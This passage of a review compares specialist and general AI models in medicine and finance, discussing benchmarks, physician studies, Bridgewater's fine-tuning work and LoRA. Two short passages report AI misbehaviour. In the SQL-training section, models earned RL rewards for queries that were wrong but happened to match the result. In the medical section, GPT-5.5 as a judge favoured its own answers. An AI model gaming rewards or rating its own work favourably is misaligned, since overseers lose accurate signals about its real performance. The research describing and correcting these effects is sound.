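The accuracy scores also deserve some caution, because physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, reading two answers and judging them on all five criteria. They are unlikely to have checked many claims against the literature. A specialist would notice a wrong drug or an outdated guideline, but might miss an invented figure from a trial.

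### Why the two studies disagree

The next table compares the two physician evaluations.

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | The hospital's private version of GPT | OpenEvidence, plus HealthBench |
| Raters | 12, with no reported matching by specialty | 149, each judging their own specialty |
| Method | Rating each answer from 1 to 4 | Choosing between two answers |
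| Criteria | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, usefulness, sources, ease of checking |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through a web page | June 2026, through an API |
| Possible conflict | NYU Langone develops its own clinical AI | OpenEvidence supplied the questions and paid the raters |

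Either OpenEvidence improved a great deal between February and June, or the two studies measured different things. Newer general models don't explain the reversal, since they should have made OpenEvidence's task harder. Both studies also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rating in the first and lost clearly to OpenEvidence in the second.

The source of the questions probably matters. In each study, the winner was the kind of system that the doctors had originally asked, and doctors may take different problems to a general chatbot than to a medical reference tool. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians asked short questions, while those in the second study were far longer. But none of the 20 randomly chosen examples in Feng and colleagues' appendix has more than 30 words, which casts doubt on length as the explanation. OpenEvidence also won on the HealthBench questions in the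 second study, although by a smaller margin (14 points on accuracy). It had lost on HealthBench in the first study, so the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation.

Different grading methods could explain the opposite HealthBench results. The first study used AI judges to mark answers against fixed lists of points, while the second had physicians compare whole answers. But AI judges do not always rate OpenEvidence poorly. When Feng's team had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was the best. They ranked the others differently from the physicians, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

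The different criteria explain part of the gap. Feng's team asked about sources and ease of checking, which suit a tool that searches the literature, while the NYU team asked about clarity, where OpenEvidence is weak. But both teams also asked about accuracy and completeness, and got opposite results. The number of raters doesn't explain this, because twelve physicians are unlikely to share a preference by chance. Matching by specialty might explain it, since a cardiologist may value a precise recommendation that another doctor finds hard to follow.

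The most important difference may be how the researchers obtained the answers. The NYU team copied OpenEvidence's answers from a web page, and 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers concerned OpenEvidence. Feng's team used the API specifically to avoid formatting errors and missing text. In the third study of 2026, described below, clinical tools scored lower when researchers queried them by hand than through an API whenever both results were available, though the test dates differed slightly, so the access method may not be the only cause. The NYU result is closer to what doctors see if the web page itself produces messier answers, but it is unfair to OpenEvidence if the copying caused the mess.

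Both studies compare finished products, so neither isolates the effect of model size or medical tuning, and OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not publish how their systems work. The general models had web search in both studies, so they could also draw on outside sources.

### Which systems give dangerous advice?

The third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other institutions who had no product among those tested. Its test uses 100 cases based on real messages in which doctors asked specialists for advice, with ten variants of each case that change details without changing the right advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A system can fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important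 one.

An update in July 2026 compared 20 language models with four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4% of cases and the general models in 8.9 to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The clinical tools also performed better on the variants.

This is the strongest evidence for clinical tools, because the researchers were independent and specialists had defined the right answers in advance. The test also covers whole decisions about a patient's care, which exam questions and quick factual queries do not. But it favours systems that list more actions, because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. When the researchers showed the models an example that encouraged complete answers, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The clinical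 tools still led as a group, but part of their original lead seems to have come from giving more thorough advice, which a user can request from any chatbot.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers published some of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they gave one model the public cases and answers in its prompt and trained another on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the comparison showed that pattern. This check would not detect whether a company had studied the scoring method and tuned its tool to write answers that score well. That is at least possible, because the researchers had shared early results with the companies.

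The companies quickly used the study in their advertising. Doximity announced that it had beaten OpenEvidence, although the differences between the four tools were not statistically significant. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score and suggested that Doximity had benefited from a second attempt. UpToDate Expert AI, which did badly in the NYU study, was not among the four tools, so the good result may not apply to it.

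General models may close some of the gap without medical training. Wu and colleagues found that general models did better when several AI models worked together on a case. Added software also helped general models in mathematics and coding.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote care plans using conventional resources, GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked. AI improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out good advice the AI gave, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. A hospital might therefore gain more from getting its doctors to use the advice well than from switching to a slightly better tool.

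### Predicting what will happen to a patient

Hospitals also want to predict events, such as which patients will soon be readmitted. A small specialised model has a much clearer advantage at this task, according to *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, November 2025). The paper comes from Oermann's group at NYU Langone, which had found general models better at answering questions. In the *Peer Review File*, the group cites this paper as the opposing view to its own *Nature Medicine* paper.

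The group pretrained the Lang1 family of models on a mixture of web text and the hospital's own patient records. It then tested them on five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death, the length of a hospital stay, a patient's other illnesses and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Without fine-tuning for these tasks, both general and medical models did poorly on all of them except predicting death, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.72 on the other four (0.5 is random guessing). After fine-tuning on past cases with known outcomes, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 model beat general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same kind of fine-tuning.

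Exam knowledge helps little with these tasks because the answers aren't in any textbook. An exam question gives the important symptoms and has a diagnosis that every competent doctor should reach. Whether a patient returns within 30 days also depends on how early the hospital discharges people, how it arranges follow-up and whether someone at home can help. Whether an insurer refuses a claim depends on the insurer's rules and how the hospital words its claims. A model can learn these patterns only from records of what happened, which a general model has almost certainly never been trained on.

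The untuned models' failure shows the value of labelled outcomes. Lang1 and the larger tuned models had all learned from labelled cases, so Lang1's lead suggests that pretraining on hospital notes also helped. Jeong and colleagues found mostly ties on clinical notes after fine-tuning, but most of their medical models had trained on published articles, which are very different from the abbreviated notes doctors write for one another. Lang1 also benefited from training on records from the hospital system that supplied the test. Another hospital would probably need its own labelled cases to get the full benefit.

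### Darwin and the end of the exam contest

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced Darwin, a model for difficult cases and research. It was the first to score 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the company's results on 660 questions:

| Model | Score | Questions missed |
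|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 |

The gap between Darwin and Claude is two questions, which could easily be due to chance. The set is also only about half of the full MedQA test. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit suggests that some official answers in medical tests are wrong or disputable, so a perfect score on an uncorrected test would be slightly suspicious. OpenEvidence may have used a version without the faulty questions. That would also help explain why three general models scored over 99%, when the best of the fourteen models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored about 94% on the full test.

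The announcement is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier complaints. In July, Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would give researchers access only for tests that were not multiple-choice and that no model could have memorised. MedQA is multiple-choice and has been public for years. The company had also advertised a perfect score before, for an earlier model on the US licensing exam itself, in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

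Darwin's results on harder tests are more informative. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports scores of 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, all ahead of the general models that the company tested. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 8 points lower than Darwin on MedXpertQA and about 20 points lower on HealthBench Professional. This suggests a specialist model can still beat a frontier model on difficult medical questions, although the test conditions may have differed.

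OpenEvidence ran the comparison itself and has not said how large Darwin is or which model it is based on. Most doctors can't use Darwin yet, because the company offers it by application to partner institutions and researchers. Its public service uses three faster models, the quickest of which answers in under five seconds. Darwin's scores are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the answers a doctor gets from OpenEvidence during a consultation.

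## In finance, what does specialist training add?

Training on financial text or exam-style questions now seems to add little by itself. Small finance-tuned models usually score below newer general-purpose models of similar size, and sometimes below the models they were made from. Training on one firm's own labelled decisions has worked better, probably because public text contains little about how that firm decides.

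### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first large finance models, which the financial data and news company Bloomberg trained from scratch with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg collected 363 billion tokens of financial text, mostly web pages, news and company filings, and added 345 billion tokens of general text so that the model could also handle ordinary language tasks. Training used 569 billion of these tokens and, by the 6ND rule, about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a third of Chinchilla's training compute.

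The team compared BloombergGPT with three general models of the time: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). On five public finance tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, while BLOOM, the best of the three, averaged 54.4. Training on financial text more than made up for BloombergGPT's smaller size relative to BLOOM.

On Bloomberg's internal tests, the benefit of specialist training depended on the task. BLOOM was slightly better than BloombergGPT at finding the names of people, places and companies in financial documents (64.8 against 62.6). When a model also had to give each company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, BloombergGPT scored 64.8 and BLOOM 45.4. Tickers are financial facts, so a model trained on financial text has an advantage.

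BloombergGPT's largest lead was in judging whether a news story was good or bad for a company. It scored 79.6, while no general model scored above 21. This gap is too large to credit to specialist training alone. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33, so the general models must have been choosing the wrong label systematically, perhaps because the prompt gave them five examples but no description of the task. BloombergGPT's training data also probably included many of the test stories, though without their labels.

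### BloombergGPT against ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as Bloomberg's paper. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), Li, Chan and colleagues soon ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same five public tests. The table compares their results with Bloomberg's published scores. For each task, the last column gives the score of a much smaller model trained only for that task. Scores are F1, from 0 to 100, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

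| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence of financial news good or bad for investors? | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Is a headline or post good or bad for a particular company? | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| What does a headline say about the gold price? | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Which people, places and companies does a loan agreement name? | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
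| Questions that need calculations from an earnings report | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, and the general GPT-NeoX did equally well on that test (61). BloombergGPT trailed GPT-4 by 35 points on judging sentences from financial news. It also trailed by 33 on calculations, such as working out a growth rate from a table, where financial vocabulary is little help to a model that can't calculate.

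Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and ChatGPT did better because they were larger. Erdil estimates that GPT-4 had about 36 times as many parameters as BloombergGPT. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 and ChatGPT to follow instructions, so size may explain only part of the gap. The headline scores are also not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a version of the dataset with six categories and Bloomberg used one with nine.

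The small task-tuned models clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and at finding names. The best name-finder was a statistical model of a type older than large language models, trained on similar loan agreements. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when it was trained on general news instead. GPT-4 beat the small model on calculations but still scored well below financial experts, who scored 89.

BloombergGPT was also expensive for a model that general ones overtook so quickly. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents an open rival, puts BloombergGPT's training cost at $2.67 million. The paper adds that markets change fast enough to make such a model outdated, and retraining it would mean paying much of that again.

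### Finance-tuned reasoning models and document errors

Later developers saved money by starting from a general model. In 2025 several applied the methods behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 to finance, producing Fin-R1, DianJin-R1 and Fin-o1. Fin-R1 and the smaller version of DianJin-R1 were both built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already tuned for general use.

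In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models on finding errors in financial documents. They collected 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, and used GPT-4o to insert mistakes, which experts then checked. Some mistakes need no financial knowledge to spot, such as a date of April 31. Others require comparing distant passages, such as when passenger growth is given as 10.9% in a report's text but 5.7% in its table. A model scored only if it quoted the faulty sentence and named the type of error.

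| Model | Parameters (billions) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, base of both finance models | 7 | 9.9 |
| DianJin-R1 | 7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning turned off | 8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned on this task | 14 | 53.9 |
| Human reviewers | – | 63.6 |

Finance tuning helped DianJin-R1 and hurt Fin-R1, but both performed far worse than Qwen3 8B, a newer general model of almost the same size. He et al. conclude that the base model largely sets the upper limit on what domain tuning can achieve. Their results support a narrower claim, that the two models' training on other financial tasks, such as answering exam questions, did not carry over well to reviewing documents.

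Training on the task itself was much more effective. It raised Qwen3 14B's score by 10.7 points, enough to pass GPT-4o, and changed its scores on five other financial tests by no more than about 2 points. But the researchers made the training examples in the same way as the test, so the model may have learned to recognise the kind of mistake GPT-4o inserts. GPT-4o was also a year old when they tested it in May 2025, so a current frontier model might well beat the tuned one.

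### Financial calculations

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) compares finance-tuned, mathematics-tuned and general models on financial calculations. Its 290 templates cover 58 topics, from compound interest to crypto finance. A program fills each template with new numbers, so models can't have memorised the answers, and works out every step of the solution.

The benchmark scores a model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer. A model's step matches a step in the correct solution only if the two are similar in wording and their intermediate results agree to within 5%. The overall score, ChainEval, gives a weight of 0.9 to the match between the two sequences of steps and 0.1 to final-answer correctness.

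| Model | Type | Correct final answers (%) | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | general, frontier in 2025 | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | general, frontier in 2025 | 82.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | general | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | mathematics | 62.6 | 55.4 |
| Mathstral 7B | mathematics | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Fin-o1 8B | finance | 52.8 | 41.5 |
| Fin-R1 7B | finance | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| DianJin-R1 7B | finance | 37.7 | 52.0 |
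| Qwen3 8B | general | 32.3 | 43.3 |

Xie and colleagues argue that well-chosen tuning can improve financial reasoning more than size alone would. But the best small model was a general-purpose one, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It beat both of the finance models built on it, and it also beat Qwen2.5-Math. The mathematical model Mathstral did slightly better than the finance model Fin-R1 on both measures, so mathematical training was at least as useful as financial training for this kind of problem. Mathstral did relatively well on financial ratios and investment analysis, and Fin-R1 on financial reporting and risk management.

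The scoring probably put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Models had at most 4,096 tokens per answer and had to number their steps in a set format, so those that reason at length may have run out of space or failed to follow the format. DeepSeek R1 got 29% of the final answers right, while DeepSeek V3.2 got 84%. Qwen3 8B also did badly here, though it did well on document errors. Fin-R1, DianJin-R1 and Fin-o1 reason at length too, which could account for part of their losses.

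### Questions with missing information

Unlike exam questions, clients' questions often lack information needed to answer them. For *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took questions in the style of two professional exams, one in English for investment analysts and one in Chinese for accountants, and removed a fact that the answer depends on, such as which accounting standard a company follows.

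On the complete questions, the general models were far ahead. In English, five of them scored between 74% and 81%, while the five finance models scored between 2% and 58%, with Fin-R1 at 54%. When information was missing from the questions, finance models achieved about a fifth of the best results across topics and question types.

That is weaker evidence for finance tuning than it sounds, because the altered questions still had an official answer and a model could score by guessing the missing fact. In English, all five general models scored 8 to 13 points higher after the researchers removed information, which suggests that many of the altered questions were easy to answer by guessing.

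Dai and colleagues therefore ran another version in which "none of the above" replaced the official answer and was always correct. Fin-R1 chose it in 84.5% of the English questions and 77% of the Chinese ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five general models, chose it in 72% and 49%. GPT-OSS 120B, a general model that the paper groups separately because it reasons at length, did better than Fin-R1 in both languages (89% and 85%). A model that tends to choose "none of the above" would also do well on this test, even if it did not detect that the official answer was missing.

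The researchers checked for this by reading the models' explanations. Fin-R1 identified the missing fact in 42.5% of the English questions. In tax problems, for instance, it pointed out that the question gave no comparable market price. The larger DianJin-R1, with 32 billion parameters, did so in 29% of the questions, and GPT-OSS 120B in 21%. This is the best evidence that some finance models have learned the useful professional habit of identifying missing information. However, the comparison covers only open-weight models and leaves out Fin-R1's base model, so finance training may not be the cause.

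Some of these figures are also doubtful because the researchers cut off answers from the models they ran themselves after 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS 120B scored 10.5% on the complete Chinese questions and 84.6% on the incomplete ones. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the limit may have stopped the model before it answered many of the complete questions.

### Models that no longer answer properly

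Some finance-tuned models fail for reasons that have little to do with finance. *FinCall-Surprise* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on material from 2,688 earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with analysts. The models had to predict whether the company's next earnings would be well above or well below analysts' forecasts. Two of the four models in the finance group, Finance-LLaMA3 8B and LLaMA-RAG 8B, were right only 12% and 10% of the time.

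Poor forecasting alone can't explain those scores, because a model that always predicted bad news would have been right about 15% of the time. Shu and colleagues found that the two models were heavily biased towards predicting bad news, sometimes wrote incoherent sentences and often ignored the required answer format. The grading program marked any answer it could not parse as wrong. The researchers suspect that too much training on narrow financial data had damaged the models' general language ability, as medical tuning has also done. That explanation is doubtful for LLaMA-RAG, because the paper they cite for that model describes a general method for training models to use retrieved documents.

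The better scores in the study don't show forecasting skill either. Good surprises were so common that always predicting one would have been right about 85% of the time, and no model beat that. On F1 averaged over the two outcomes, which gives the rare bad surprises equal weight, the best models scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. An earnings call may not contain enough information to predict results three months later, in which case neither a larger model nor a finance-tuned one would help.

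### Exams and analysts' research

When the necessary knowledge is public, a general model can often look it up. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, on 1,560 questions from mock exams for the CFA, a qualification for investment professionals. Most of the mistakes came from gaps in knowledge. Giving the models relevant passages from the official course material substantially improved their results, especially on complex cases, without further training. These models are now old, but the method works with any model.

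Vals AI, a company that tests language models, uses more realistic tasks in its Finance Agent benchmark. Models answer the kind of question a junior analyst might get about public company filings. They have to find the right document, apply the right financial convention and carry exact figures through several steps.

General models have improved quickly at this. The Decoder reported an early result of 48.3% for OpenAI's o3, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. By May 4, 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was a point behind, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 scored 60.4%. The test changed between the two results, so part of the 16-point rise may not reflect better models.

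Vals AI released a second version, *Finance Agent v2*, on May 12. In its mid-2026 standings, Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models, was the most accurate and cost less to run than the best Claude models. Developers have released several stronger models since then, so the order may have changed.

### Bridgewater's document filter

The best case for specialist training in finance comes from Bridgewater, a large hedge fund. Its investors receive more news, research and email than they can read, and the firm wanted a model to pick out what matters. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, describe the project, a collaboration with the AI company Thinking Machines. They tested models on six tasks:

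- deciding whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- telling routine research documents from those with new analysis, and finding the last page of the new part
- finding where the standard text begins in a document
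- finding where the standard text begins in an email

The researchers first gave five frontier models a prompt that only stated the task. They then had investors write detailed instructions. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks, measured against the investors' answers.

| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Expert prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1 | 74.3 |
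| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6 | 78.0 |

The instructions helped partly by letting models choose between "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant", which improved how they sorted articles. A news story about a small company's stock market listing, for example, is clearly financial but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Automatic methods for improving the prompt didn't help further, and no model reached the 80% that the investors wanted before relying on it.

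The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 235B, an open-weight general model. It reached 84.7%, making 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 with the expert prompt, and cost 13.8 times less per task to run. Its 6.5-point lead was much smaller than the almost 30 points the expert prompt had added to GPT-5.5's score, so a firm that hasn't yet written down what its experts want should probably do that before fine-tuning a model.

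### How Bridgewater trained the model

The first difficulty was getting accurate labels. According to Bridgewater's own version of the paper, the firm initially bought them from outside vendors whose staff were not investment experts, and many were wrong. Having experts check every label would have cost too much, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents and sent experts only the cases where the model disagreed with the label. This saves a lot of expert time but misses any wrong label that the model has learned to reproduce. The team used a separate set of documents for the final test.

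It then trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, much as VibeThinker's developers had done for mathematics. This alone gave a large improvement but left the model below 80%. Three changes raised its accuracy further:

1. The team gave the model one batch of examples from each task in turn. This worked 12.1% better than mixing the tasks within each batch.
2. It limited how far a single update could change the model. The answers used in training come from a slightly earlier version of the model, so the program weights each token by how much more or less likely the current version is to write it. A method called CISPO caps these weights, and the team set different limits for increases and decreases. This was 10.1% better than the standard method.
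3. It penalised the model for moving too far from a teacher, which was an earlier copy of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if it had set a new record on a separate set of examples. This was 3.1% better than keeping the original Qwen3 as the teacher throughout.

Each percentage compares a change with a different alternative, so adding them up would not give the total gain.

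### Why a larger model can't supply private judgement

A larger model may interpret an article more accurately, but the article's relevance also depends on which investment firm is asking. Suppose 60 out of 100 firms would want to read it. Without information about the particular firm, a model of any size can do no better than to answer "relevant" every time, which is right for 60 firms and wrong for 40.

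Bridgewater's investors found it hard to explain their judgements, so a written prompt could capture only part of their reasoning. Their labels capture more of it, because an investor can reliably mark an article as uninteresting without being able to state the rule. These labels exist only inside the firm, so a frontier developer could not collect them by gathering more public text. This may be why newer models gained so little. With the expert prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by less than a point, although general models were improving quickly on Vals AI's questions about public filings.

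The argument fits some of the six tasks better than others. Choosing articles for an investor takes judgement, but finding where the standard text begins in an email is closer to following a convention that most readers could learn from examples. The published averages combine all six tasks, so they don't show how much of the tuned model's lead came from learning investors' judgement.

Bridgewater also ran the test itself, on documents its staff had selected and against its own investors' answers. Outsiders can't check which articles a Bridgewater investor ought to find interesting. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result because the team trained the model on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The cost comparison covers only running the models. A firm would also have to pay for the training and the experts' time, so whether it saves money overall depends on how many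 documents it processes.

The result also does not show that a small model is enough. Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, making it larger than GPT-3 and more than four times the size of BloombergGPT. The researchers did not report tuning a smaller model on the same labels, or giving a frontier model many labelled examples in its prompt. A frontier model tuned on Bridgewater's labels might do better still, though it would probably lose much of the cost advantage.

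## When is a small model tuned for one task worth building?

Tuning a model for one task is usually less risky than tuning it for a whole field. A medical or financial model has to handle whatever users type, which may be very different from its training data. A task-tuned model gets one kind of input and returns one kind of output, so its training examples can closely match the inputs it will receive in use. Whether it also saves money depends mostly on the volume of work and on how soon a cheap general model can do the task equally well.

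### Small models against GPT-4 in 2024

In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten base models, with about 2.5 to 8.5 billion parameters, on each of 31 tasks and compared the resulting 310 models with GPT-4. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 1, though the measure differs between tasks.

| Task | Best tuned small model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of tweets about COVID-19 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
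| Classifying legal clauses | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Finding names in text | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Finding chemicals and diseases in text | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Sorting customer support calls | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing a query for one database table | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| MMLU, the broad academic exam | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The small models did best at sorting and labelling text, and GPT-4 was far ahead on programming and broad knowledge. Over all 31 tasks, the best small model for each task averaged 0.756 and GPT-4 averaged 0.661. This comparison slightly favours the small models because the researchers picked each task's best model after seeing the scores. All 310 small models together averaged 0.688, only 0.027 above GPT-4. Among the small models, the 7-billion-parameter group beat the 2-billion-parameter group on 29 of the 31 tasks.

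GPT-4 probably lost some points because it didn't know which labels were expected. It scored 0.014 at assigning topics to Reuters news stories, which is hard to explain as a failure to understand the news. The small models had trained on hundreds or thousands of examples, while GPT-4's prompts contained brief instructions and no more than one. Better instructions might have closed much of the gap, as they did for the general models that Bridgewater tested on its document filter. The researchers also worked for Predibase, which sold fine-tuning services.

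### How low-rank adaptation works

Zhao and colleagues trained their models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method works as follows:

1. The training program freezes all 16.8 million numbers in W.
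2. It creates two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W.
3. The model now uses W′ = W + γBA in place of W, where γ is a fixed scaling number. The product BA has the same shape as W. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
4. Training on labelled examples changes only A and B.

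The 8 in this example is the rank. A low rank restricts how the adapter can change the model, but a narrow task usually needs only a limited change. Schulman points out in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that tuning data contains far less information than pretraining data, so updating every parameter seems wasteful.

An adapter for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes, according to *Heirloom* (2026). One copy of a base model can therefore serve many tasks. Zhao and colleagues ran 25 adapters on a single graphics processor, and switching between them for 100 simultaneous users added only about 7 milliseconds to each request.

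### Tuned models against newer general models

Small tuned models can still compete on narrow language tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that tuned models with under a billion parameters rivalled untuned frontier models at extracting relationships from text, such as which person works for which company. But the result can depend on which model the tuned one is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

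The most ambitious recent claims come from Noeri, a company that sells specialised AI systems. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) reports Noeri's results for its own product, which is built mainly on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows each system's highest score in per cent, with the cost per task in brackets. Noeri's figures are only for the versions built on DeepSeek.

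| Benchmark | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench: finance and law | 66.0 ($0.13) | 55.4 ($0.52) | 40.2 ($0.06) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym: business operations | 50.4 ($0.02) | 35.8 ($0.39) | 22.0 ($0.04) |
| Harvey LAB: legal work | 40.5 ($0.92) | 18.5 ($6.40) | 7.7 ($1.29) |
| AutomationBench: office workflows | 57.5 ($0.09) | 56.0 ($0.35) | 48.9 ($0.15) |
| HealthBench Professional | 66.1 ($0.02) | 59.2 ($0.07) | 61.0 ($0.01) |
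| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7 ($0.30) | 74.8 ($0.58) | 75.8 ($0.42) |
| LabBench2: biology research | 80.0 ($0.08) | 70.3 ($0.54) | 81.4 ($0.13) |
| MLCR: medical records | 79.9 ($0.02) | 79.9 ($0.15) | 73.5 ($0.07) |

Noeri's lead is large on the first three benchmarks. On AutomationBench, its lead is small enough to be due to chance, although a more expensive version of Noeri built on Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.8% at $0.49 per task. On the last three benchmarks, Noeri is about level with the better of its two rivals. The comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Opus 5.5 on many tasks.

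These results don't isolate the effect of tuning, because Noeri changed the data and the surrounding software as well as the model. On PRBench, the untuned DeepSeek model scored 48.7% at $0.018 per task. Noeri's cheapest listed version scored 57.4% at $0.021, so together the changes added 8.7 points for an extra $0.003 per task. Its best version added 17 points but cost seven times as much as the untuned model. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is similar in size to its predecessor, V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, it is small only by frontier standards.

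### Bridgewater's database-query model

Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* page announced another specialist in August 2026, a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Queries are usually written in the language SQL, and a program can check one by running it and comparing the result with that of a reference query. This let the researchers train Kimi K2.6, a general open-weight model, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a LoRA adapter.

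Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found that the quality of the training examples mattered more than the quantity. Experts checked about 2,500 examples from BIRD, a public collection of questions and queries, and found at least one error in 61% of them. Training on the corrected examples raised Kimi's accuracy by 7.2 points. Training on the original collection, almost four times as large, lowered it by 7.0 points because the model learned to copy the mistakes.

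Even with clean examples, about a third of the rewards in a trial run went to queries that were wrong in general but happened to give the right result. One query averaged the prices of individual items instead of whole orders, which made no difference because each of the customer's orders contained only one item. The researchers reduced the reward when another program could show that two queries were not equivalent. They also penalised the model for not explicitly checking its query against the definitions supplied with the question. Together these changes added another 2.8 points.

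The finished model scored 91.4% on a corrected set of 498 BIRD questions, at $0.035 per question. Taking the most common result from 16 attempts raised the score to 93.0% and the cost to $0.56. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (2026) reports scores in the mid-80s for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at around seven or eight times the cost.

The claim that the model matches humans is less certain. The human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD's original test questions, not the corrected set. If the original questions have as many faulty reference answers as the rest of BIRD, people may have lost marks for correct queries.

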